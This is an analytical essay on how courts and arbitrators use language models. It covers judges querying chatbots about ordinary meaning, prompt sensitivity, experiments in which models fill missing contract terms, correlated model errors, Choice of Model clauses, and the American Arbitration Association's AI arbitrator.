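The dispute in *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 D.C. Court of Appeals case, was about common knowledge. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. The trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. Two of the three appeal judges reversed because prosecutors had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog showed signs of distress. The government had argued that everybody knows what happens to a dog in a hot car.

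Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long, in that heat, with the windows down a few inches. ChatGPT answered with an unqualified yes. He then asked about the facts of an older case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees. ChatGPT answered roughly "it depends" and listed five factors, including how long the dog was outside, which he had already specified. Three of his clerks repeated the hot-car question, and each got an answer that began with yes.

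Deahl claimed only that if a statement is true, that is weak evidence that it is common knowledge, and if it is false, that is strong evidence that it isn't. He didn't treat ChatGPT as a guide to what people commonly know, because its answers can include facts most people don't know, such as that niobium is the forty-first element.

The majority had doubts about ChatGPT too, and queried it themselves. In an earlier case, the court had held that a jury couldn't simply infer that a clean, working, ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car was likely worth $3,000 to $5,000. The majority suggested that if a chatbot's confidence were enough to fill a gap in the evidence, the earlier decision would look wrong as well. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*. It answered that the car probably was,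 but that certainty would depend on things like mileage and condition, which is close to what the court had held.

Each side got an answer that helped it, and nobody was cheating. The answers differed because one side had asked about a likely price and the other about certainty.

More seriously, Deahl's hot-car question left out both facts the majority relied on, the shade from a tree and an animal control officer's testimony that Cinnamon looked fine after some forty minutes in the car. Deahl thought the video showed hardly any shade, and that the dog was panting and would have got worse, so from his point of view there was little to mention. But the judges disagreed about those points. The burst-pipe summary that omits the hospital stay has the same fault, but Deahl printed his question, so any reader can see what it left out.

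The third judge, Howard, wrote separately about the use of AI. He praised both colleagues and found "no delegation of decision-making" in their use of it. This seems right, since Deahl had plenty of other reasons for his conclusion and called the exchange a bit of colour. Howard worried more about confidentiality, because a judge who uploads the briefs to a public chatbot might reveal who is on the panel before the court announces it, or leak a draft ruling.

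But once a court has a secure tool, Howard thinks it could use a model to summarise briefs, draft the account of the facts and perhaps attempt some of the analysis. This would delegate far more of the work than asking a model about a hot car does. Howard also describes why a court might want this help. Two of the court's nine seats were empty, and it had stayed the same size while the trial courts and agencies whose decisions it reviews had grown enormously.

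Some courts have already gone beyond asking what words mean and use AI to help write judgments. Lord Justice Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the result in a judgment. He explained that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph himself. German courts use systems that extract facts from case files and assemble draft judgments, according to *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026). A judge who gets a draft in an unfamiliar case has less knowledge to check it against than Birss had.

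### Asking the same thing in different words

Newsom was unsettled when Claude first gave him two different answers to the same question, since a printed dictionary doesn't change from one moment to the next. The answers differed mostly because chatbots choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. He then decided that this variation counted in the chatbots' favour. People asked in the street what "physically restrained" means would also word their answers differently, but those answers would share a common core, which Newsom takes to be the ordinary meaning.

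This is a good reply to the worry about random variation, but a model may also change its answer when the wording of the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Suppose a judge asks a model whether a policy covers a claim, and it answers yes 98% of the time under one wording but only 30% of the time under another, equally fair one. A judge who asks the first version ten times has about an 82% chance of getting ten yeses, and will probably feel reassured, though the ten runs don't test the second version. Newsom's thirty runs all used the same sentence, so they have this weakness too. His use of three models helps a little, but they were trained on much the same text and may well share a mistake.

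The legal scholar Jonathan Choi found that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to how the prompt is phrased, which model answers, and how the researcher turns the output into a verdict. For example, a researcher can read the model's written reply or look at the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word, and these can give different verdicts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) built on this work with a large set of interpretation scenarios and systematically controlled changes to the prompt. It concluded that training on huge amounts of text isn't enough to prepare a model for ordinary-meaning analysis.

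These studies tested models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may answer more consistently, but a judge can't assume they do, and a model that gives the same answer however a question is worded could still be wrong.

There is also some doubt about what a chatbot's answer is evidence of. Newsom's best argument is that the models learn from ordinary people's writing. One version of GPT-3.5 trained on 400 to 500 billion words, ranging from novels to comment threads, so its predictions ought to reflect how people talk. But a chatbot's answers don't reflect that text directly, because its developers also train it towards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer (Sarma 2026, *Agency and Architectural Limits*). Brandon Waldon and colleagues, a group of linguists and legal scholars, argue that features of this development process make chatbots easy for legal interpreters to misuse.

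*Prompting from the bench* adds that a model asked about meaning probably draws on what people say about language, which can differ from how they use it. Someone may say that landscaping means plants, then call the man who laid the patio a landscaper. A court that cares about ordinary usage wants evidence of how people use the word, but a question like "what is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" is more likely to turn up what they say it means.

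Newsom found that ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, though in parts of the American South the word means a knitted hat. That definition could mislead a court hearing a dispute between an Alabama clothing shop and its supplier. Newsom also notes that courts want the meaning a word had when the law or contract was written. A current model is trained mostly on recent text, so it may be unreliable on what a phrase meant in 1890.

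(Some critics go further and say that nobody can grade such answers at all, because legal meaning has no answer key, an objection that Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, try to meet by hiding terms from real contracts and asking models to recover them.)

Dictionaries aren't a safe alternative, because a judge can pick the definition that suits the desired result, and judges seldom explain how they chose. Surveys avoid some of that, but Newsom is surely right that courts can't poll the public in every case, and people are also sensitive to how questions are worded. Newsom recommends trying several wordings on several models, publishing every question and answer, and reporting the range. This costs almost nothing. A court could also let each party propose a wording before anyone sees an answer. In *Ross*, the question would then have mentioned the shade.

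### The case for letting a model judge

Newsom insists that he isn't proposing "robo judges", but others are more open to the idea. Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases at the US Supreme Court, gave the briefs from that court's 2023–24 term to Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, and asked it to decide the cases. It reached the same result as the justices in 27 of the 37 cases they had decided by then. In the other ten, Unikowsky often found the model's analysis more persuasive than the court's.

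The score is less impressive than it sounds, because the Supreme Court usually reverses about two thirds of the decisions it reviews, and a person who guessed "reverse" every time wouldn't do much worse than 27 out of 37. Unikowsky's assessment of the reasoning is more interesting evidence, because he knows the field very well and could compare the opinions. But it is one lawyer's assessment, and the model had excellent briefs from both sides, while the homeowner with the burst pipe will probably write a page and a half and leave out the important fact.

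*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a more modest case that scholars make for using models in interpretation. They expect models to be more accurate than a judge with a dictionary, because a model approximates how most readers would understand the text. They also expect interpretation to become much cheaper and more consistent, since judges would have less room to pick the definitions that suit them.

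Speed may matter most for a court with a long backlog. A tenant waiting for a ruling on a deposit might reasonably prefer a correct decision from a machine this week to a slightly better one from a person in two years. People who defend human judging ought to count that delay as a disadvantage of their view.

A model is also easier to test than a judge. A researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name or race, and measure how its answers differ. Nobody can do that with a sitting judge, who will remember the case after the first reading.

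Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. They gave the judges different versions of the case, varying whether the file made the defendant sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions and precedent had little detectable effect, although only about eight judges saw each of the four versions.

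Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rule and disregards everything else about the case. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

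The model arguably did the job properly and the judges didn't, because whether a defendant is likeable has no bearing on the legal question in the appeal. But judges' responsiveness to sympathetic people may also lead them to notice when a rule has produced a cruel result that nobody intended. A strict formalist would always hold the homeowner to the 30-day deadline, even if the homeowner was in hospital. That is a virtue if the legislature wants strict deadlines. If it wrote a strict deadline expecting human officials to bend it occasionally, replacing them with a formalist changes the law without anybody amending it.

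### Why judging might have to stay human

Joseph Avery, a law professor at the University of Miami, asks whether a model's rulings would be law in the full sense if the model could, on paper, do everything a good judge does. He calls this the "hard" problem, borrowing the term from the philosophy of consciousness, and contrasts it with "easy" ones such as bias and secrecy. The easy problems may take decades to solve, but people can at least describe what a solution would look like.

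In several of the arguments he collects, law consists of people giving reasons to one another. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar who defends "a rule of persons, not machines", thinks due process requires not only the right steps but also a person who hears you, responds to your arguments in good faith and is answerable for the result. Avery imagines a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. A machine could process her statement and return a faultless decision, but by offering her a hearing, the court seemed to promise that somebody would listen to her and then take responsibility for the decision. On this view, judges can't delegate their thinking even to something that thinks better, just as jurors can't send someone more capable in their place.

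This is a strong argument about hearings. It is weaker for most institutional judgments, because most of them never involved a hearing. The claims handler doesn't meet the homeowner, and somebody who disputes a parking fine by post may get a standard letter back from a person who spent ninety seconds on it. If being heard is what matters, a good deal of human decision-making already fails the test, and automating it would take away less than Pasquale's argument suggests. (It might still take away the chance to insist on a hearing.)

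Other arguments concern the judge's own point of view. Joshua Davis argues that moral judgment requires consciousness. In his view, a judge has to hold reasons as their own and be open to blame for acting on them, and processing sentences about blame doesn't make a program open to it. This makes the case for human judges depend on whether machines can be conscious, which nobody can currently settle. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson avoid this problem by arguing that in a democracy, whoever passes judgment under the law should also be subject to it. Unlike a model, a human judge who sets an unreasonable standard for "reasonable" care may have to meet it one day.

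Sarma tries to prove the point from how developers build the models. He argues that following a norm means treating some acts as off limits, whatever the benefits. Training a chatbot on human ratings compresses every value into a single score, so honesty and politeness can be traded off against each other. Sarma concludes that such a system can only imitate respect for a norm.

The weak point in the argument is the step from how a model is trained to how the finished model works. A trained model isn't maximising a score when it answers a question, and knowing that a scoring process shaped it doesn't show what it ended up computing. Natural selection also works on something like a single score, and it produced people who refuse bribes. Sarma is more convincing on human reviewers, who may become box-tickers themselves if they have to check a stream of polished outputs against targets.

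A blunt reply to all of these arguments is that law is whatever the authorised procedure produces. If a legislature gave a model the power to decide parking appeals, the model's decisions would bind people, whatever philosophers thought of them. Avery accepts that this might settle whether a decision is *valid*, but says it doesn't address whether people would respect the decision, which researchers can partly measure.

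In an earlier study, Avery showed people the same court ruling on the use of a public park. He told some that the court had worked alone, others that it had used AI for the research, and others that AI had done the research and written the opinion, which the court merely approved. He concludes from this and related evidence that people see law as somewhat less authoritative when a machine writes it.

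Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found a similar gap in two experiments on "robot judges". Participants thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer, but the difference narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could follow. In some comparisons the AI did as well as the human. Participants' doubts were mostly about whether the machine would be accurate and thorough, and they seemed to care less about whether it would let the parties speak or understand their point of view.

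That is awkward for Pasquale. If people distrust AI judges mainly because they expect mistakes, their distrust should fade as the machines improve and people notice. He could still be right, since people could come to accept a court that has stopped listening to them, and he would presumably think that worse. But those who want judging to stay human probably can't count on public opinion. Like Smith, they will have to rely on the argument that litigants are entitled to have their cases decided by an office that can be held to account.

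### Colombia's line between help and substitution

Schneier and Sanders note that a Colombian judge was the first to say publicly that AI had helped with a ruling. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had to decide whether a health insurer should cover the costs of an autistic boy's treatment. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether an autistic child is exempt from paying fees for therapy, and it answered yes. Padilla ruled for the boy and included the exchange in his decision.

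Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024, in ruling T-323. It held that Padilla had not breached the right to due process, which includes the right to a decision by a judge, because he had reached his decision and worked out the reasons for it before he consulted ChatGPT. The court said that judges may use such tools for support but not to replace human reasoning, and that they must disclose that they used the tools and check the output. It also told the council that runs the judiciary to write guidelines.

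The line makes sense in principle but is hard to police, because it depends on whether a judge made up his mind before or after consulting the chatbot. Padilla's questions, like Newsom's second one about the trampoline, were about the issue he had to decide. If he had asked them before making up his mind, the published ruling might have looked the same. A court that took the test seriously could ask judges to save a dated draft with reasons before they open a chatbot. This would take little effort and give an appeal court a record to review.

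Even an honest judge who decides first gets less protection from the rule than it seems to offer. People like to hear that they are right, so if the model makes the same mistake as the judge, the consultation makes the judge more confident in a doubtful conclusion. This is why Newsom kept worrying about answers that matched what he already thought. The consultation is most valuable when the model's answer differs from the judge's, and the judge then has to be willing to reopen the question. In that case the model has influenced the decision after all, probably for the better.

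The Colombian test suits a judge who consults a chatbot at the end of a case. It is harder to apply when a model summarises the briefs before the judge has read them, which is the use Howard had in mind, because that judge has no earlier decision to point to.

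## Language models that supply missing contract terms

A judge can ask a chatbot what a word like "landscaping" means, but when a contract is missing a term, such as one covering the homeowner's hotel bills, there is no word to ask about. Lawyers have long regarded filling such a gap as choosing a term rather than reading the contract, which would make it a poor task to delegate. In August 2026 two American law professors, Arbel and Hoffman, published experiments in which language models filled gaps much better than lawyers did. They argue that gap filling is closer to interpretation than most scholars suppose.

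### Why courts fill gaps

Contracts leave out terms for several reasons. Sometimes nobody thought of the problem. Sometimes both sides thought of it, agreed about it and didn't bother to write it down. And sometimes they knew they disagreed but signed anyway, because arguing the point might have lost them the deal. A court reading the contract years later can't tell from the missing term alone which of these happened.

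Judges can refuse to fill a gap in a contract. In 1916 New York's highest court declined to enforce a promise of a "fair share" of profits because it was too vague. But refusing also helps one party and hurts the other, so courts usually try to work out what the parties would have agreed to. English judges imagine a bystander who suggests the missing term during the negotiations. If both sides would have replied "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract.

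A famous American example is *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917). A fashion designer had given Wood the exclusive right to market her designs in return for a share of the profits, but the contract didn't expressly require Wood to make any effort. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that it implied such a duty, partly because Wood's right was exclusive, so the designer would earn nothing if he did nothing.

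Because the bystander is imaginary, the judge supplies the reply. Scholars have generally assumed that the rest of a contract is weak evidence of a term it leaves out. If so, a judge who claims to reconstruct the bargain may be imposing a personal view of what is fair or efficient. Some scholars therefore want courts to apply default terms, the standard terms that the law supplies when a contract omits something. Others want courts to leave most gaps unfilled. Arbel and Hoffman noticed that both groups relied on the same untested assumption about the rest of the contract.

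### Grading an answer that nobody has

Testing a model's legal interpretations requires known correct answers to grade them against. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that legal meaning has no such accessible "ground truth". If it did, courts wouldn't need to interpret anything. A researcher can compare a model's answers with a survey, a dictionary or a judge's ruling, but people can dispute whether any of those is correct.

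One example is Adam Unikowsky's test of Claude on 37 Supreme Court cases. Claude disagreed with the justices in ten of them, which count as errors if the justices' rulings are treated as correct. But Unikowsky thinks Claude often reasoned better than the justices in those ten. If he is right, the rulings are not a reliable standard, and Claude's agreement with them in the other 27 cases doesn't prove much about its accuracy either.

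Arbel and Hoffman avoid this problem by removing a clause from a signed contract. They then invent a dispute that the clause would have settled and ask readers to pick the outcome from four options. Because they have the original clause, they know what the parties agreed. Developers train language models in a similar way, by hiding words and checking the model's guesses against the original.

This is a good answer for contracts, because contract law already aims mainly at what the parties intended. It would work less well for a statute, where lawyers disagree about whether the legislature's intention is the right thing to look for.

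### The extra truckload of bottles

One of the contracts came from a lawsuit between Milo's Tea Company and a bottle maker, CKS Packaging. Milo's had agreed to buy all the plastic bottles it needed from CKS. In the invented dispute, Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months, and then Milo's refuses to take them.

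The hidden clause allowed CKS to deliver and bill for stock that it was holding because of a purchase order *or a forecast*, if the stock had become obsolete or had sat there for more than three months. Readers saw the rest of the contract and had to say whether CKS could make Milo's pay:

- No, because the parties hadn't agreed to use forecasts for planning inventory.
- No, because Milo's only had to pay for signed purchase orders.
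- Yes, because Milo's gave a projection and CKS relied on it.
- Yes, because CKS had held the bottles for a long time without a purchase.

According to the answer key, Milo's must pay because of the projection. The clause also mentions three months, which gives some support to the option about holding the bottles, but Arbel and Hoffman reject that option because CKS made the bottles only in response to the forecast. They are probably right, but they had to interpret the clause to reach that answer, so their method greatly reduces the ground-truth problem without fully removing it.

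Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* reports that lay readers chose the correct answer 61.6% of the time and lawyers only 37.5%. Most of the lawyers who answered incorrectly thought that Milo's only had to pay for signed purchase orders, and their comments show that they believed this was the industry default. It may well be, but these two companies had agreed on something else, and the lawyers' experience of ordinary supply contracts led them to misread the agreement.

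The models did better than the lawyers, answering correctly in 84 of 120 runs. A correct answer led to a follow-up question about price. Under the hidden clause, CKS could choose between the current market price ($8,950) and the cost of raw materials plus storage ($6,400). None of the 84 runs got this right, though random guessing would have produced about 21 correct answers. In 81 runs the model chose the contract price of $8,516, and in the other three it let CKS choose between the contract price and the market price.

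Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the price list in the contract's first section misled the models. A court that followed the models would have found for the right party but awarded it $434 less than the market price it was entitled to charge. The sum is small, but the error shows that a model can pick the right party without recovering the term that entitles that party to win.

### How much the models got from the contract

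The other two contracts were a booking agency's agreement with a touring rapper and an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm. Across all three contracts, 465 lay readers chose the right outcome 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and six leading models 88%. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The difference between the lawyers and judges and the lay readers was not statistically significant. About 26% of the human readers also got the follow-up question right, compared with 54% of the model runs.

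The models might have been reciting what such contracts usually contain, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test with only each contract's title. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so about two thirds of the models' improvement over guessing came from knowing how such deals normally work. The booking agreement was unusual, and the models did barely better than chance without its text. On the fee agreement and the bottle contract, they did just as well without the text.

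In another version, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side but kept the questions and options the same. Accuracy fell to 60%. Hoffman takes this as proof that the models were reading the contracts, because their predictions changed with the text. But the predictions presumably should have changed in most of the rewritten contracts, and the paper calls the models excessively obstinate.

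All of these gaps were artificial, which may have made them easier to fill. When people write a clause, they often refer to it elsewhere in the contract, and those references wouldn't exist for a term that nobody wrote. The rapper's contract, for instance, had another section stating that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to its commission, which nearly gave the answer. Hoffman suspects that written terms are harder to guess, because people don't bother to write down the obvious, but he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

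Recognising the right answer among four is also easier than writing it. Arbel and Hoffman asked models to reconstruct a hidden clause in their own words for each of 145 new contracts, and another model graded the results. The models succeeded 53% of the time from a description of the dispute alone and 61% when they could read the contract. On the disputes that models found hardest without the contract, reading it raised their accuracy from 26% to 49% on a yes-or-no question about who should win, which is still no better than a coin flip. Hard disputes are also the most likely to reach a judge, because people tend to settle when both sides can see who would win.

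### A thousand disputes and one kind of mistake

Arbel and Hoffman also tested the six models on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the US securities regulator in 2025 and 2026. Overall accuracy was 87%. It was 98% for promissory notes, which are mostly standard text, and 61% for indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate. If the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, the models were right 93.6% of the time. If it departed from the default, they were right 59.8% of the time. (A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, so the split is approximate.)

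Those figures together imply that about 18% of the clauses were unconventional. Suppose that courts everywhere came to rely on such models, and that 1,000 disputes about missing terms had the same mix:

| | Conventional term | Unconventional term | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Model's accuracy | 93.6% | 59.8% | 87.5% |
| Wrong predictions (rounded) | 52 | 72 | 125 |

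This may be a better total than human judges would achieve, though nobody gave lawyers the same 119 contracts. But more than half of the mistakes are in fewer than a fifth of the disputes, and they mostly hurt people who bargained for an unusual term and may have paid for it. In one licence that all six models got wrong, the parties had agreed that the licensee could transfer its rights to anyone without asking. That licensee would lose in a court that relied on the models, because most licences don't allow this.

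The number of errors also depends on how many disputes involve unconventional terms. If half of those that reached court did, the models would get 233 wrong. A court can't send just the unusual contracts to a human, because it doesn't know which they are. Arbel and Hoffman tried to predict which contracts would be difficult by screening them with weaker models, but found no reliable benefit.

Checking one model's answer against a second model's offers limited protection, because the models often got the same contracts wrong. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. If each model is wrong in 125 disputes out of 1,000, both would be wrong in about 16 if their errors were unrelated, but in about 75 with a correlation of 0.54. A litigant who appealed against a wrong prediction to a court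 with a different model would therefore lose again about 60% of the time.

Some of that correlation arises simply because certain contracts are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one should expect, which depends on how one accounts for question difficulty. Here, the split between conventional and unconventional terms would alone produce a correlation of only about 0.15, so the models must also share other difficulties. It makes no difference to the litigant whether two models fail together because they learned from the same text or because the contract was unusual.

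Models share errors on other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. That measure tends to be high, though, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Using several models is more helpful for identifying doubtful cases than for deciding cases by vote. All six models were right on 87 of the 119 contracts and gave the same wrong answer on two, so their unanimous answers were right about 98% of the time. A court could accept unanimous predictions and leave the other quarter of its disputes to a judge. In 1,000 disputes, every model would still give the same wrong answer in about 17, and a person who had bargained for an unusual term would face a unanimous prediction against them.

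Each court would have a good reason to use the most accurate model available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared decision rule can look best to everyone who adopts it and still leave society worse off than separate, less accurate judges would. Human judges also make mistakes together, as the lawyers did with the bottles, but they disagree with one another more than the models do, so a business with an odd contract might at least find a judge who reads it as the parties meant it.

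### Predictions as evidence

Arbel and Hoffman would let the parties offer a model's predictions as evidence, rather than have judges feed in a contract and adopt the output. In a dispute like the one over the bottles, the bottle maker's lawyers might present a model's prediction, with 87% confidence, that a missing term would have made forecasts binding. They would have to disclose the model, its version, the exact prompt and settings, and whether it could search the web. The buyer's lawyers could run their own query with another model and different wording. The judge could order more runs or appoint a neutral expert, and would then explain how much weight the predictions deserved in a judgment that could be appealed.

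A judge who privately asks a model about a contract has in effect commissioned an expert report that neither side can cross-examine. Arbel and Hoffman therefore want judges to tell the parties before consulting a model. This is a stricter standard than Newsom and Deahl followed, since the parties in their cases saw the questions only when the opinions came out.

This is much better human review than the claims handler's six minutes per file, because the other side has a strong motive to find the mistake. It works less well when both sides' models make the same mistake. A party with an unusual deal would then need other evidence, such as emails from the negotiations, and a judge willing to give it more weight than the two models' answers. The experiments also scored choices among options, which doesn't establish that a prediction offered with 87% confidence is right 87% of the time. The procedure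 is also expensive. Two companies can each hire an expert to argue about prompts, but a tenant disputing a deposit usually can't afford one.

### Choosing the model in advance

Lawyers who can choose a model after the dispute begins will choose one that favours their client. To prevent this, Arbel and Hoffman propose a Choice of Model clause, which names the AI model and procedure to use in disputes about the contract's meaning or omissions. Parties already choose which country's law applies, and some choose a dictionary. Derivatives contracts borrow an industry body's definitions, and courts generally respect that.

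Grimmelmann and colleagues objected to this idea before Arbel and Hoffman developed it. A model's answer can depend on the question's wording, as *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also found, so the parties would have to agree on the wording as well as the model. The right wording often depends on the dispute, and if the parties can foresee the dispute well enough to agree on a prompt, they could agree on the outcome instead.

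One reply is that the clause also covers disputes nobody foresaw. But Arbel and Hoffman expect sensible parties to do nearly what the objection recommends. Before signing, both sides would run the draft through the named model, ask it what might go wrong and see how it would fill each gap. They could write a term wherever they disliked the answer, which would leave few accidental gaps.

The remaining gaps would be of two kinds. In an endorsed silence, both parties saw the prediction and were happy with it, so they left the point out. Enforcing the prediction respects their choice. In a strategic silence, at least one party disliked the prediction but kept quiet, because objecting might have started an argument that wasn't worth having. Enforcing the prediction would hold that party to a term it never wanted, though some lawyers would reply that signing after seeing the prediction is consent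 enough.

Suppose that Milo's and CKS had tested their contract with a language model, which predicted that Milo's must pay for bottles made on a forecast, and that they had left the contract silent on the point. The silence was endorsed if Milo's purchasing manager accepted the prediction, and strategic if the manager disliked it but hoped the issue would never come up. To tell which it was, a court would have to look at which queries each company ran and what its negotiators discussed. Lawyers will anticipate this, and some will advise clients to keep their doubts out of writing. The party that likes a prediction also has good reason not to mention it.

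The named model may also change. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that a clause without a version number should cover later versions, as references to industry standards usually do. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment that makes this look risky. Its writers, who help run the dispute platform Kleros, gave models 99 real disputes between customers and a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the company in 86% of them. The next version, Opus 4.8, ruled for it in 95%, because it placed a heavier burden of proof on customers and read ambiguous terms in the company's favour. (ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the company in all but three cases.)

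A customer who signed under the older version would have had worse odds a few months later, even though nobody had amended the contract. Specifying the model version in the contract prevents that, but only if the developer keeps the old model available for the life of the contract, which may be thirty years for a lease. The Kleros paper recommends large panels of models instead. Panels should reduce the effect of differences in how models tend to judge, like the one between ChatGPT and Claude, but not the effect of mistakes that all the models share.

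### Whether to enforce the predicted term

Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model can help estimate what the parties would have agreed to, but a judge must decide whether to honour it, because that is a normative judgment. They expect models to strengthen this part of a judge's work. If predictions are good, people will settle the predictable disputes, and judges will spend more of their time on fairness and public policy.

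In principle the boundary is in the right place, but it may be hard to maintain because the prediction isn't purely factual. A model succeeds mostly by predicting what is usual, which depends partly on the law's default terms, and earlier judges and legislators chose those terms for policy reasons. What is usual also depends on who normally has more bargaining power. If landlords usually get their way, an accurate prediction of what a landlord and tenant would have agreed will favour the landlord.

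Rizner suggests in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model may itself be a legal judgment. Some lawyers think a contract is a promise and that breaking it deliberately is wrong. Others think it is an option to perform or pay damages. A model that leans toward one view could fill a gap about deliberate breach differently from a model that leans toward the other, and the judge would see only a percentage.

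The boundary also depends on someone raising the normative question. Suppose a model predicts, with 80% confidence, that the homeowner's insurance policy would have excluded hotel bills. A good lawyer would argue that the homeowner never negotiated the policy and had nowhere else to sleep. A homeowner without a lawyer may treat the prediction as the answer, and so may a busy judge, especially if judges must give written reasons only when they depart from it.

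Settlement makes this harder to detect. Parties who settle according to the prediction do so even in the 125 cases where it is wrong. The licensee with the unusual licence follows a lawyer's advice to give up, so although judges keep their discretion, none can use it in that case.

It would help here too if the judge wrote a dated note, before seeing any prediction, on whether the contract's silence looks deliberate and whether there is some reason, such as unequal bargaining power, not to enforce what the parties would have agreed. A court could also track the share of predicted terms that its judges decline to enforce. If that share fell towards zero over ten years while the disputes stayed much the same, judges would still formally decide whether to enforce a predicted term, but in practice they would be enforcing whatever the model predicted.

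Arbel and Hoffman cite Kulveit and colleagues' paper and acknowledge the danger that each use of AI may be defensible while the combined effect gradually becomes harmful. They argue that lawyers can keep control of AI through disclosure, adversarial argument and Choice of Model clauses. This is plausible for large commercial cases, in which both sides can pay for these safeguards.

### Contracts with less to recover

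Consumer contracts involve little bargaining, so it is odd to ask what the parties would have bargained for. Arbel and Hoffman still think that using a model may be no worse than asking what consumers reasonably expect. Surveys are expensive, and people's expectations come largely from the one-sided contracts they already have. A model's prediction is at least cheap to challenge. But it may favour the company, as Arbel and Hoffman accept. Many courts would read an ambiguous term against the company that drafted it, but Opus 4.8 read one in the company's favour. A Choice of Model clause makes matters worse if the company writes it, because the company can test several models on its past complaints before it picks one.

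Arbel and Hoffman are more cautious about using models in disputes involving people whose customs differ from the majority's. In one Florida case, an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel disagreed about whether an agreement to hold a Passover Seder, the ritual meal, included a second one. Orthodox and Reform Jews had different practices, and a prediction based on ordinary hotel contracts could easily miss that. Arbel and Hoffman would keep models out of such disputes unless the parties had asked for them in a Choice of Model clause. But a judge would first have to notice the custom, and a model's confident answer might discourage the judge from looking for it.

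The method assumes that people wrote the contract. Its terms fit together because somebody traded a lower price for a longer warranty, or gave way on one point to win another, so the visible terms are evidence about the missing ones. But companies are starting to let AI agents assemble contracts. A model might predict the hidden terms of those contracts extremely well because a similar model wrote them, and its success would show only that the two models are similar.

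*Contractual Deepfakes* (Mik, 2026) explains that contract law judges people by what they say, write and do, rather than by what is in their minds. Under this objective theory, a signed document counts as the parties' common intention, whether a lawyer typed it or a computer generated it. A court should therefore enforce the terms the agents wrote. The theory is less helpful when the agents left a term out, because no one had an intention about that term, even a hypothetical one that fits the rest of the bargain.

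Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts may come to look at the instructions people gave their agents. An instruction can settle some disputes, such as whether a company wanted to limit its liability. But if a tea company's buyer told an agent only to get enough bottles for the summer at a good price, the instruction won't show who should pay for a truckload that nobody needs.

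## Arbitration awards drafted by AI

Arbel and Hoffman want judges to treat a model's prediction as evidence and write the decision themselves. Some construction companies can already let a model draft the whole decision in arbitration, a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to let an arbitrator, often an experienced lawyer or engineer, settle their dispute. Courts will enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, but they seldom ask whether it was right.

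The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs arbitrations, launched an AI system for drafting awards on 3 November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The "AI arbitrator" takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards.

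### From opting in to a signed award

Suppose a plasterer says that a builder owes $40,000 for a finished job, and the builder says the plaster cracked. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a sheet of questions and answers, describes what would happen:

1. The plasterer and the builder both agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.
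2. Each of them uploads their claims and evidence.
3. The system summarises what each party submitted, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
4. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the final award.

The parties don't see the draft award. The American Arbitration Association says the system is still not a black box, because the parties have already checked the system's summaries. According to a more recent description on the product page for the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the system now also identifies the key issues and writes a structured account of the case, which the parties can edit before the arbitrator evaluates it. With this useful step, a builder in a dispute involving cracks could object that the account treats them as a side issue.

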